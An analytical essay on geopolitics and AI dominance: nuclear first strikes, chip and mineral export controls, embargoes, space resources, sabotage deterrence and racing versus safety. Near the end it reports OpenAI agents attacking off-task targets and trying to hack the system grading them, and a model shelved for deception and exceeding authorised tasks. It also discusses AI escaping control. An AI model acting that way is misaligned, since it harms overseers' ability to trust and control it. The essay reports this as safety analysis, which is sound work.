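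If American planners are right, a leader could gain some bargaining power well before it could disarm a rival completely. American policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, so the ability to launch even an imperfect first strike might make American threats more believable. Most academic specialists disagree, because they think a few surviving weapons would be enough to deter an attack.

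### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The US tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. During those 49 months, the American monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from installing communist governments across Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin for almost a year.

One reason was that the US had few bombs, fewer than 100 even in 1948. Most were about as powerful as the ones it had dropped on Japan, and it relied on slow bombers to carry them. It could have killed huge numbers of people, but it might not have destroyed Soviet industry or stopped the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

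American leaders also lacked the will. According to Winter-Levy, they thought the public would not tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. They may also have thought they had more time. In July 1949, American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. A leader in AI could likewise overestimate how long its lead would last.

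The comparison with the US nuclear monopoly works well for weapons that have to be manufactured. The US needed years to turn its invention into a large arsenal, and its advantage in bombs was greater in the early 1950s than at any time during the monopoly. Satellites and interceptors designed by AI would face the same kind of delay. Software would not, because its owner can copy it as soon as it works, so the monopoly is of little use for predicting the effects of a cyberattack.

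A country leading in AI today would have a stronger reason for restraint than the US had in the 1940s, because its rival could already retaliate with nuclear weapons. But it might have less reason to worry about the death toll. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that very accurate missiles could use much smaller warheads, and that a first strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. He thinks governments have been willing to start wars with death tolls of that size before.

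Even complete military superiority might not bring political control. The US had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and lost both wars. Robot soldiers and police might make occupation easier, though the side with the lead would need to build a lot of them.

### If the rival has the same AI six months later

If the leader needs three years to build the sensors and interceptors for a first strike, a rival that gets the same AI after six months has two and a half years to prepare. It can use that AI to find weaknesses in the leader's system, improve its own software defences and design better decoys. The rival only has to keep some of its weapons from being destroyed, so it doesn't need to match the leader weapon for weapon.

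Amodei argues that countermeasures against a country with very powerful AI would require AI of comparable power. If so, a rival five years behind would be in serious trouble, but one six months behind would soon have the AI it needed. But many of the measures Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe do not need such AI, so the rival could start on them as soon as it became worried.

Slow construction can hurt the rival as well. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that states take a very long time to modify their strategic forces, and that faster science could expose weaknesses before the modifications are finished. A rival with a new design for a quieter submarine would still have to build it. The rival's safety would therefore depend on quick measures, such as moving its launchers around, keeping more submarines at sea or going on higher alert.

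Winter-Levy considers the relative speed of the two sides crucial. If AI gives the leader new capabilities faster than its rival can adapt, the rival will be vulnerable at times. The most dangerous periods would come from better software for analysing intelligence and attacking networks, because the leader could use it with missiles it already had. At ten times today's pace of research, a six-month lead might be enough to find most of the rival's mobile launchers, but the leader would also need to find all of the rival's submarines in that time.

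Rivals might fear a first strike even if the leader never gained this ability. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that such unjustified fear could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

### The best case for dominance

Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence would invent things nobody has thought of, perhaps including a way to deactivate every nuclear weapon remotely. Fearon objects that if we can imagine it having any ability that physics allows, we cannot argue about what anyone should do. He also thinks some limits would remain. For example, superintelligence could not predict a general's route of attack if the general chose it by tossing a coin in private.

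Pimpale's case is better because it doesn't depend on undiscovered science. He argues that deterrence has lasted because a first strike would be too expensive, and that AI could change this by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker on each exchange. If only the defender has advanced AI and the price of its interceptors falls to $100,000, building more of them makes sense. The same savings could pay for satellites that track submarines and launchers.

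Pimpale's figures do not quite support this. He predicts that AI could cut costs tenfold, but a fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold cut. After a tenfold cut, the interceptor would cost as much as the missile. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration account for 49 to 69 per cent of spending. Making both free would cut costs only two- or threefold, so the rest of the savings would have to come from cheaper parts and manufacturing.

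A leader that had outgrown the world wouldn't need interceptors to be cheaper than missiles. If it had 100 times its rival's output, it could spend $10 on defence for every $1 the rival spent on attack and still use only one-tenth the share of its output that the rival did. It could afford satellites, underwater drones and interceptors together, and could keep replacing them as the rival adapted. North Korea's survival does not disprove this, because the US has never spent even a few per cent of its output on disarming North Korea.

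This is the strongest connection between economic growth and military dominance, but it requires a large economic gap and years of construction. Pimpale also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same because the rival lacks advanced AI. If the rival gets the same AI six months later, its missiles and decoys become cheaper too. The leader would then have to rely on its larger economy, and a six-month lead makes that economy 100 times as large as the rival's only if output doubles about every four weeks.

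## Denying a rival chips, materials, markets and space

The leader in AI can try to lengthen its lead by keeping rivals short of what they need to grow, and the rivals can do the same to the leader. The US already restricts China's access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and China restricts exports of minerals that American factories need.

| Measure | What it restricts | Position in December 2026 |
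|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, October 2022 | Sales of advanced AI chips to China | In force, with case-by-case licences for some chips |
| US tool controls, October 2022 | Sales to China of machines for making advanced chips | In force; Congress is considering a stricter law |
| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | Renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | In force; existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence |
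| Chinese licences, April 2025 | Exports of seven rare earths | In force |
| Wider Chinese controls, October 2025 | Five more rare earths, and foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese curbs on sales to the US | Gallium, germanium, antimony and some other materials | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |

### American controls on chips and tools

The first American controls covered any AI chip at least as powerful as Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. The US later added more chips, tools and companies, and in December 2024 it added the fast memory that AI chips need. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical history from 2025, points out that the controls also involved Japan and the Netherlands, which make chipmaking tools and did not want to take part.

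In December 2025 the US partly reversed course. President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A month later, the US began reviewing license applications case by case instead of refusing them almost automatically. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the US and proof that American buyers would not run short.

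Nvidia's chip sales to China were much smaller than critics had feared. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire had considered what would happen if China bought three million H200s in 2026. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of that generation in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them. At roughly $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips.

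Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in other countries. The rule of 19 November 2026 tries to stop this by requiring a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, which is about 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the US fears buyers there will pass them on.

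The export controls have failed to keep large numbers of restricted chips out of China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). That much power could run roughly a million H100s with their servers and cooling.

The MATCH Act, a proposed US law, would tighten the controls on chipmaking tools. It would cover ASML's second-best class of chip-printing machine, including support for machines already in China, and would give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls (EconoTimes, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access*, 2026). The Dutch technology site IO+ estimated that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk (*ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise",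 according to Chinese state media (People's Daily Online, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026). On 8 December, IO+ reported that the bill might have to wait until 2027 (*U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

Controls on chipmaking tools should have longer-lasting effects than controls on chips. Janet Egan and Michelle Nie argue in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) that a tool ban limits China's own chip production for years, while a chip ban limits what it can buy today.

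### Chinese controls on minerals

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. China does most of the mining and over nine-tenths of the refining, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, China has required export licences for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into the strong magnets used in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Many robots' motors need such magnets too.

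These controls had an effect within weeks. China's magnet exports in May 2025 were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, according to Chinese customs figures, and Ford shut a car plant in Chicago for a week for lack of magnets. China then issued more licences, and exports recovered by August.

China's October 2025 controls went further by covering foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign chips made with American technology. China suspended the controls for a year after trade talks, then in November 2026 extended the suspension by only two months. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reported that China also kept its restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US suspended for about two more months. These short extensions let China threaten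 new shortages every few weeks without having to cause any.

American chip controls work more slowly than restrictions on magnets, because a car factory constantly needs new magnets while a data centre can run the same chips for years. A chip ban therefore does most of its damage by preventing a rival from adding computing power.

### Whether the chip controls worked

McGuire argues that the controls have held China back. In late 2025 the best American AI chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans implied a 17-fold gap by 2027. Some of the chips Huawei planned for 2026 were weaker than the one it was already selling. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could not get past the generation of manufacturing technology that Nvidia last used for the A100. Even on very generous assumptions about its factories, Huawei would make about 5 per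 cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2 per cent in 2027. Epoch's later estimate for 2026, just under 4 per cent, fits these forecasts well.

*China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls have mainly helped China's own industry. For decades the Chinese government urged companies to buy Chinese chips and tools, but they mostly preferred better foreign ones until they feared being cut off. Chinese toolmakers had 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the controls, 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. A laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built a machine like ASML's best, with help from former ASML engineers and parts from older machines.

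Market shares can mislead, though. CSIS cites a projection that Chinese companies would supply half of China's AI chips in 2026. If the US blocked every foreign chip, their share would rise to 100 per cent even if they made no more chips. The toolmakers' gains also seem to be mostly in equipment for older types of chip, and China's big subsidies began in 2014, eight years before the controls.

The controls have probably both left China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have and given it a stronger reason to build its own chip supply. The effect on China's AI models is less clear, since they are only about seven months behind. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds little evidence, past or present, that a gap created by export controls lasts long. The gap might not need to last long, though, if AGI arrives within a few years.

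Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) similarly argued in February that strict controls make sense only if superintelligence is near, and that AI progress had reached a plateau. The first claim is reasonable, but the second now looks wrong, since OpenAI's agents doubled the share of research tasks they could finish from March to October.

### What would be scarce after AGI

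If AI and robots could do nearly all work, labour would no longer limit how much a country could produce. The country would still need energy, minerals, land and factories, and most of the world's supply of these is outside any one country. The US has about 6 per cent of the world's land and a sixth of its manufacturing. China makes more than four-fifths of the world's solar panels, which an American economy running on solar power would need in enormous numbers.

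Denial could therefore do more damage than it does now. Today, when workers are scarce, a shortage of magnets holds up a few industries. The same shortage could hold up most of the growth of a country that was trying to double its stock of robots every year.

By Binder's figures, a fast-growing economy could afford much more expensive ores. But an embargo cuts off the supply at any price until new mines and refineries open. Opening a mine usually takes more than a decade, though much of that time goes to exploration, permits and raising money. A superintelligence might find it quicker to design products that don't need the missing material. Some electric motors already work without rare earths, but they tend to be heavier or less efficient.

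Losing foreign markets would probably matter less than it does now. AI companies need revenue from customers to buy chips, and Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China before the controls. A country whose robots built more robots could expand without selling them abroad. It would still need exports to pay for its imports, so a boycott would hurt it most in the early years.

### An embargo against the leader

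If the US got AGI six months before anyone else and every other country then stopped trading with it, it would lose imports worth about 14 per cent of its output, which a fast-growing economy could soon make up. Particular goods would be harder to replace. Nvidia's best chips come mostly from Taiwan, much of their memory from South Korea, and the machines that print them from the Netherlands.

The chips already in American data centres would keep working. If the stock of chips would otherwise have doubled every nine months, after a year without new ones the US would have about 40 per cent of the computing power it had expected. Its software could keep improving. At today's pace, training would become about six times as efficient over that year, although a shortage of chips for experiments might slow this. An embargo would therefore slow an industrial explosion more than a software one.

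The damage depends mainly on how long the US would take to replace the missing goods. Call that time R, and suppose the US has a stockpile that lasts for a time S. If the embargo then takes away a fraction s of its growth, and the other countries keep growing as before, the lead shrinks by

s × (R − S)

The table assumes a stockpile of three months.

| Time to replace the missing goods | Lead lost if growth stops | Lead lost if growth halves |
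|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | None |
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks |
| 1 year | 9 months | 4½ months |
| 3 years | 2 years 9 months | 1 year 4½ months |

A six-month lead would survive an embargo on anything the US could replace within six months, but not one that stopped growth for nine months, as in the third row.

At today's speed, replacing chip supplies takes years. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started mass production in late 2024, using imported machines. Replacing rare earth supplies has taken even longer. China cut shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, and more than a decade later Japan still bought about 60 per cent of its rare earths from China, down from about 90 per cent. Japan could have moved faster if the embargo had lasted, but it had little reason to pay for expensive substitutes once Chinese supplies returned.

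An embargo that began as soon as the US had AGI could therefore wipe out a short lead. It would be much less useful later, once robots could build a factory in weeks. A government that expected an embargo would also stockpile chips and machines beforehand. In Sytsma's simulations, too, early denial worked better than late denial when technology was self-reinforcing.

The other countries would also have to stick together. Each would lose access to the best AI and one of its largest customers, and any of them could make a lot of money by secretly selling to the US. If they expected the US to replace their goods within a month or two, they would expect to gain almost nothing from these sacrifices.

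### Countries that hold the chokepoints

The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could each hold up the production of advanced chips. Davidson proposes that these and other "middle powers", such as Britain, use this kind of leverage before they lose it. He thinks the US needs their help to stay ahead of China, so they should offer it in return for continued access to the best AI. They would ask for the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces.

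Their fear of losing access is reasonable. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes an American letter that required a licence before Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could go to any foreign person worldwide, in allied countries as well as in China.

Davidson thinks access might be enough to keep these countries rich, because most of the factories and workers that AI would make more productive are outside the US. If the US refused them access, the only alternative he can see is China. He argues that they should be willing to stop sending chips to the US and turn to China if China offered them better access.

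Some of them would struggle to make this threat credible. China claims Taiwan as its own territory, and Japan and South Korea rely on American troops for their defence. The US also has chokepoints. ASML makes the light sources for its machines in California. Samsung and SK hynix, the South Korean memory makers, now need annual American licences to get chipmaking tools for their factories in China, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) considers Europe's main levers weak.

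A smaller threat might work better. ASML could deliver machines to American factories a few months late, or the Dutch government could refuse to join new controls on China, as it is already threatening to do. The four countries would have much more leverage if they acted together, since the US would then have to replace several suppliers at once. So far the Dutch have used their position mainly to protect ASML's sales to China, which does not help them get access to American AI.

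Davidson suggests that if the US seemed about to dominate the world anyway, the middle powers should first ask it to pause. If it refused, they should ask it to build a superintelligence that would never help to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. In return, other countries would keep trading with the US and leave its data centres alone, and the US could still become far richer than everybody else.

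Davidson sees a serious problem with this second plan. The promise would mean little if the US could retrain the AI, switch it off or build another one without the restriction. To make it binding, the US would have to permanently hand military and political power to AI, which many Americans would consider insane. Other countries would also struggle to check that it had done so, because they would have to work out whether people and other AIs together could still overpower the protected one. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war.

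Both plans depend on how quickly the US could do without its suppliers. If replacing ASML took three years, the Dutch government could bargain for much of that time. If it took three months, the Dutch would have to settle their terms before the US had superintelligence.

### Taking the resources of space

A country could also outgrow the world by taking resources that nobody owns yet. In his Forethought essay, Davidson mentions the high seas and patents, but the largest such resource is sunlight. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy. A country that captured the rest could in principle increase its output about a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials to build the collectors.

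People now use about one nine-thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight. If energy use doubled every year, it would match that sunlight in about 13 years. A country undergoing an industrial explosion would therefore have a practical reason to move into space within a decade or so.

Davidson separates two ways of dividing these resources. In the first, each country takes a share of the solar system equal to its share of world output. This leaves every country's share unchanged, but it can make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose better technology has given the US 90 per cent of world output. Once the US runs out of things to invent, other countries can catch up by copying its technology. But if the US has already taken 90 per cent of the solar system, they can have equally good technology and still be limited to the remaining 10 per cent.

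The second possibility is that the winner takes nearly everything, which could make a country dominant even if it was not dominant before. Davidson thinks this is plausible but doesn't try to settle it. Suppose, for example, that two countries have equal economies, one gets self-copying machines into space six months before the other, and each keeps whatever its machines reach first. If the machines double every month, the first country will have 64 times as many as the second and end up with more than 98 per cent of the resources. If they double once a year, it will get only about 59 per cent.

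A six-month lead could therefore be decisive in space even if it made little difference on Earth. The first country would also need to defend what it took. Nothing physical would force a later rival with equally good technology to respect the claim, and the rival might attack the collectors or launch sites.

Other countries would have a strong reason to stop the leader's first launches if they expected it to take everything and then dominate them. Davidson suggests that the leader might reassure them with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty, but they would have to believe that it would keep this promise even once it had a billion times their energy.

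### Whether the Outer Space Treaty would stop it

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming sovereignty over outer space, the moon or other celestial bodies, or appropriating them "by means of use or occupation". More than 110 countries have joined it, including the US, China and Russia. A company cannot easily avoid the treaty, because each government is responsible for what its companies do in space and must supervise them.

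But the treaty lets every country explore and use space freely, and it has no rule on who owns material extracted there. A 2015 US law lets US citizens own and sell what they extract from asteroids or the moon, but disclaims US sovereignty over those bodies. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The 1979 Moon Agreement would have put such resources under international management, but no major space power joined it.

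Solar collectors would be even harder to prohibit, because a collector orbiting the sun doesn't occupy a celestial body. A leader could build billions of them without formally claiming territory. Other countries could argue that filling the best orbits amounts to appropriation by occupation. The treaty requires countries to consult each other about harmful interference, but it doesn't create a court to decide such disputes or a force to carry out rulings.

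The leader could also withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty, which allows any country to leave on one year's notice. If its machines doubled every month, it would have about 4,000 times as many by the end of that year. An agreement on how to divide the solar system would limit a leader more than the present ban on claiming any of it, and would be easier to reach before countries knew which of them would get there first.

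## What rivals might do before the leader pulled ahead

A rival that expected the leader to outgrow it would have its best chance of preventing this at the start, when the two economies were still fairly close in size and the leader had not yet used its AI to build better defences. The rival might therefore act early rather than wait while the leader's economy kept doubling.

### Why the leader's promises might not help

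Fearon gave a general reason for this in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). War harms both sides, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer to fighting. They may still fail to reach it because of what he calls a commitment problem. A state that is getting stronger can offer its rival a good deal today, but once it is stronger it can demand better terms for itself, and no court can hold it to the original deal. The rival may therefore fight now, even if the rising state has no plans to attack it.

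Suppose a rival expects to end up with W if it acts now, after counting the costs and the risk of retaliation. If it waits, it expects the leader to leave it with L. The leader can also hand over something worth T today that it can't take back later. A rival that cares only about the average result acts now if

W > L + T

Suppose the rival values its present position at 40 points, domination by the leader at 2, and the likely result of sabotage at 25. If it puts the probability of domination at x, waiting is worth 40 − 38x points, so sabotage is the better choice once x passes 39 per cent. If the leader gives the rival something worth 10 points, the threshold rises to 66 per cent. But if the worst the rival expects is a fall to 30 points, sabotage is never worthwhile.

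For a rival six months behind, L depends mostly on how fast the rival expects the leader to grow. The lead would hardly be worth a war if the leader's output doubled once a year, but it might be if output doubled every month. So rivals would have the strongest reason to interfere if a lead of a few months would be decisive.

A rival would act on its belief about the leader's advantage, which might be wrong. American leaders have encouraged the belief that the advantage would be enormous. President Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

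Fearon's article also argues that wars can start because states have private information and reasons to bluff. Rendall and colleagues think AI could make this worse. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks.

States have sometimes attacked a rival's weapons programme early. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The US seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the US or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks as harmless as AI research. But they think either might take the risk if the other's AI was clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

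China could also disrupt the chip supply. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to AGI. A blockade of the island would stop most deliveries of the best chips without damaging any American data centres, though it would also cut off Chinese buyers and could easily lead to war.

### Deterrence by sabotage

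Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage could prevent a showdown. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War.

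Rivals would have a motive to act whether or not the project went well. If the leader kept control of its superintelligence, it could dominate them, and if it lost control, the AI could threaten everyone. A promise by the leader never to attack would address only the fear of domination.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible actions:

1. Spying on a project's staff, messages and buildings
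2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants
4. Physical attacks on the same targets
5. Attacks on many data centres at once, or threats against targets unrelated to AI

Their model for the second step is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

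Hendrycks and colleagues also think the leader could not protect itself well enough. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Burying them would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site before it was finished. They therefore believe that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers. They want governments to keep MAIM stable by agreeing not to fortify data centres, much as the US and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

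A rival could stop the leader from outgrowing the world without destroying its project, by sabotaging it until the lead was gone. If each ruined training run delayed the leader by three months, two would erase a six-month lead, while erasing a five-year lead would take 20. Short leads are therefore much easier to erase, provided that the rival can keep its own project running.

Sabotaging the leader could be difficult, because the leader can use sabotage too. The best American models are already far better at hacking than Kimi K3. If the leader's AI were that much better at both attack and defence, the threat would no longer be mutual, and it could use sabotage to lengthen its lead.

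### Whether the threat would work

Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work, according to a 2025 blog post of that title by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney. One problem is knowing when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but an intelligence explosion might look from outside like ordinary heavy use of a data centre. If AI progress were ten times as fast as it is today, a rival that noticed five weeks late would have missed about as much progress as now takes a year.

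Hendrycks and colleagues think spying would give enough warning. They argue that spies could get into most AI companies through a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging app Slack. The threat of sabotage would also let states demand inspections. AI systems could inspect a project's code on site and report only whether it was keeping to agreed limits, without revealing any secrets.

Spying would help a rival find out what the leader was doing, but not necessarily how dangerous it was. Even the companies often can't tell how capable a new model is until they have tested it for weeks. Spying would also become less useful if, as Kokotajlo expects, AI took over the research and fewer people knew the important secrets.

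Escalation is a more serious problem, since both sides have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain their escalation ladders in advance, so that neither side mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a wider war. They also suggest building data centres far from cities. They favour cyberattacks that look like ordinary bugs because these would cause little diplomatic damage, but an attack that nobody notices can't deter anyone. If a state instead proved that it could get into a rival's systems, the rival would find the flaw and fix it.

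The leader could also spread its work over many data centres and keep copies of its models in all of them. Each of the big American companies already has computing power in more than one place. Against a leader that did this, a rival might have to attack dozens of sites or threaten something else the leader valued, which is the top step of the escalation ladder. The rival's best response to dispersed computing would therefore increase the risk of escalation.

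MAIM seems most likely to work by delaying the leader. A few cyberattacks could set the leader back by weeks or months, and fear of them could make it spend more on security. MAIM is much less likely to stop a determined leader for years.

### Why the case for racing may defeat itself

Many people who want the US to race think the first country with superintelligence could defeat any other. Katzke and Futerman assume this for the sake of argument, and also that governments are rational and understand the stakes. They argue that a country with these beliefs should not race.

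If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished. The US could avoid this danger in only three ways. China might not realise how important superintelligence was, but then it would not be racing, and the US would have no reason to race. The US might try to keep the project secret, but that is probably impossible at the scale required. Or China might expect to win the race itself, in which case the US could easily lose.

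If the US got past this danger, it would have to control an AI that could defeat the armed forces of a superpower, and racing would leave it less time to learn how. If it did keep control, the few people in charge of the AI could have more power over other Americans than any democracy could check. Amodei of Anthropic has acknowledged a similar danger. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. So a company or a small group of officials might outgrow the world, rather than the US as a whole.

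Katzke and Futerman conclude that the US and China face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does too, and races only because it fears that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

Suppose a country values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, both racing at 2, and holding back alone at 1. It should hold back if it thinks the other side is more likely than not to do the same. If holding back alone would be a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1, the country would need to be at least seven-eighths sure of the other side's restraint before holding back. A bigger prize for the winner therefore makes trust harder and inspections more valuable.

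The argument is strong against people who expect a sudden and total military advantage. It is weaker against people who want the US to stay ahead for ordinary economic reasons, since gradual growth would give China less reason to attack. But gradual growth would also give rivals time to catch up, so the US would be much less likely to outgrow the world.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion without accepting that the winner would dominate. They think the benefits of winning are doubtful, that racing raises the risks of nuclear war and of losing control, and that cooperation could deliver most of the same benefits much more safely. This is the more useful argument if the lead is only months long, because the leader would then run all the risks of racing for an advantage it might not keep.

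Rendall and colleagues add that China may not be racing at all. Its government does not talk or act in public as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first, and neither China nor the United States has imposed the kind of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could start one. However, their evidence is mostly about China's public behavior, and a government trying to catch up quietly would behave in much the same way.

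### The case for staying ahead

The main argument for racing is that one country's restraint does not bind another. In the Washington Post column *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026), Chris Brose of the defence company Anduril contrasts AI with Cold War missiles. If the Soviet Union got ahead in missiles, the US could catch up by building more. But better AI helps build better AI, so Brose thinks a country that fell behind might never catch up.

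A lead could become permanent if AI sped up AI research so much that rivals couldn't copy the leader's advances fast enough to catch up, but nobody has yet shown that this would happen. If an American lead would be permanent, China has as much reason to fear it as the US has to fear a Chinese one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes a more cautious case for staying ahead. He calls for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet.

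His plan has three steps. Each leading company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, as Anthropic has committed to do. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments because some of this coordination might otherwise be illegal. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, if they could find ways to check compliance.

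According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks that if the democracies slow down by themselves, they should give up no more time than their lead over China. If they gave up more, Chinese projects could take the lead, run the safety risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and perhaps gain the power to dominate democracies with AI-driven drones.

Leavy (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that the plan would help Beijing. Beijing also criticized the plan, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The essay proposing it also urged Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubted that the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

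Bauschard agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what the US needs to lead in. China could have worse models than the US and still use AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control and then treating it as an obedient tool of whichever country is ahead.

The contradiction is less serious than it sounds, because a country could build superintelligence first and still lose control of it. Coming first is therefore worth much less unless the country has also solved the problem of control.

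### Spending the lead on safety

A leader can use each month of its lead to grow or to make its AI safe, but not both. If it is six months ahead and stops development completely, its rival catches up in six months. If it continues at half speed, the rival takes a year to catch up, but the leader makes only six months' progress in that time. Either way, the leader gets six extra months for safety and ends up with no lead.

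Aschenbrenner argued that the US should build a large enough lead to give up some of it for safety work during the intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan assumes both that China would let the US get that far ahead without starting a war and that the American government would then choose to use the time for safety work.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment, meaning getting AI to do what its developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. But US models are only about seven months ahead of China's, so the extra time would have to come from slowing China down, perhaps with tighter chip controls, or from an agreement with it.

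Eli Lifland, who works on AI forecasting, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that even two years would not be enough to make the risk very small. He thinks it would take many years, so the US probably needs a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he thinks the US should continue as slowly as it could without losing.

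Amodei disagrees. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed principles for legislation, including a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Alexander (2026) argues in *Against SURA* that if nobody can arrange a global pause, careful companies should wait until they are on the brink of superintelligence and then "burn the lead", using all of it for safety research before a less careful competitor catches up. The delay would be most useful then, because the companies could study very advanced AI and use it in the research. Alexander calls this a dangerous fallback. It would require the companies to recognise the brink when they reached it and to trust AI they did not yet know to be safe.

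### Whether the owner would be in control

The growth argument depends on the superintelligence doing what its owner wants, which nobody can guarantee even for today's models. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

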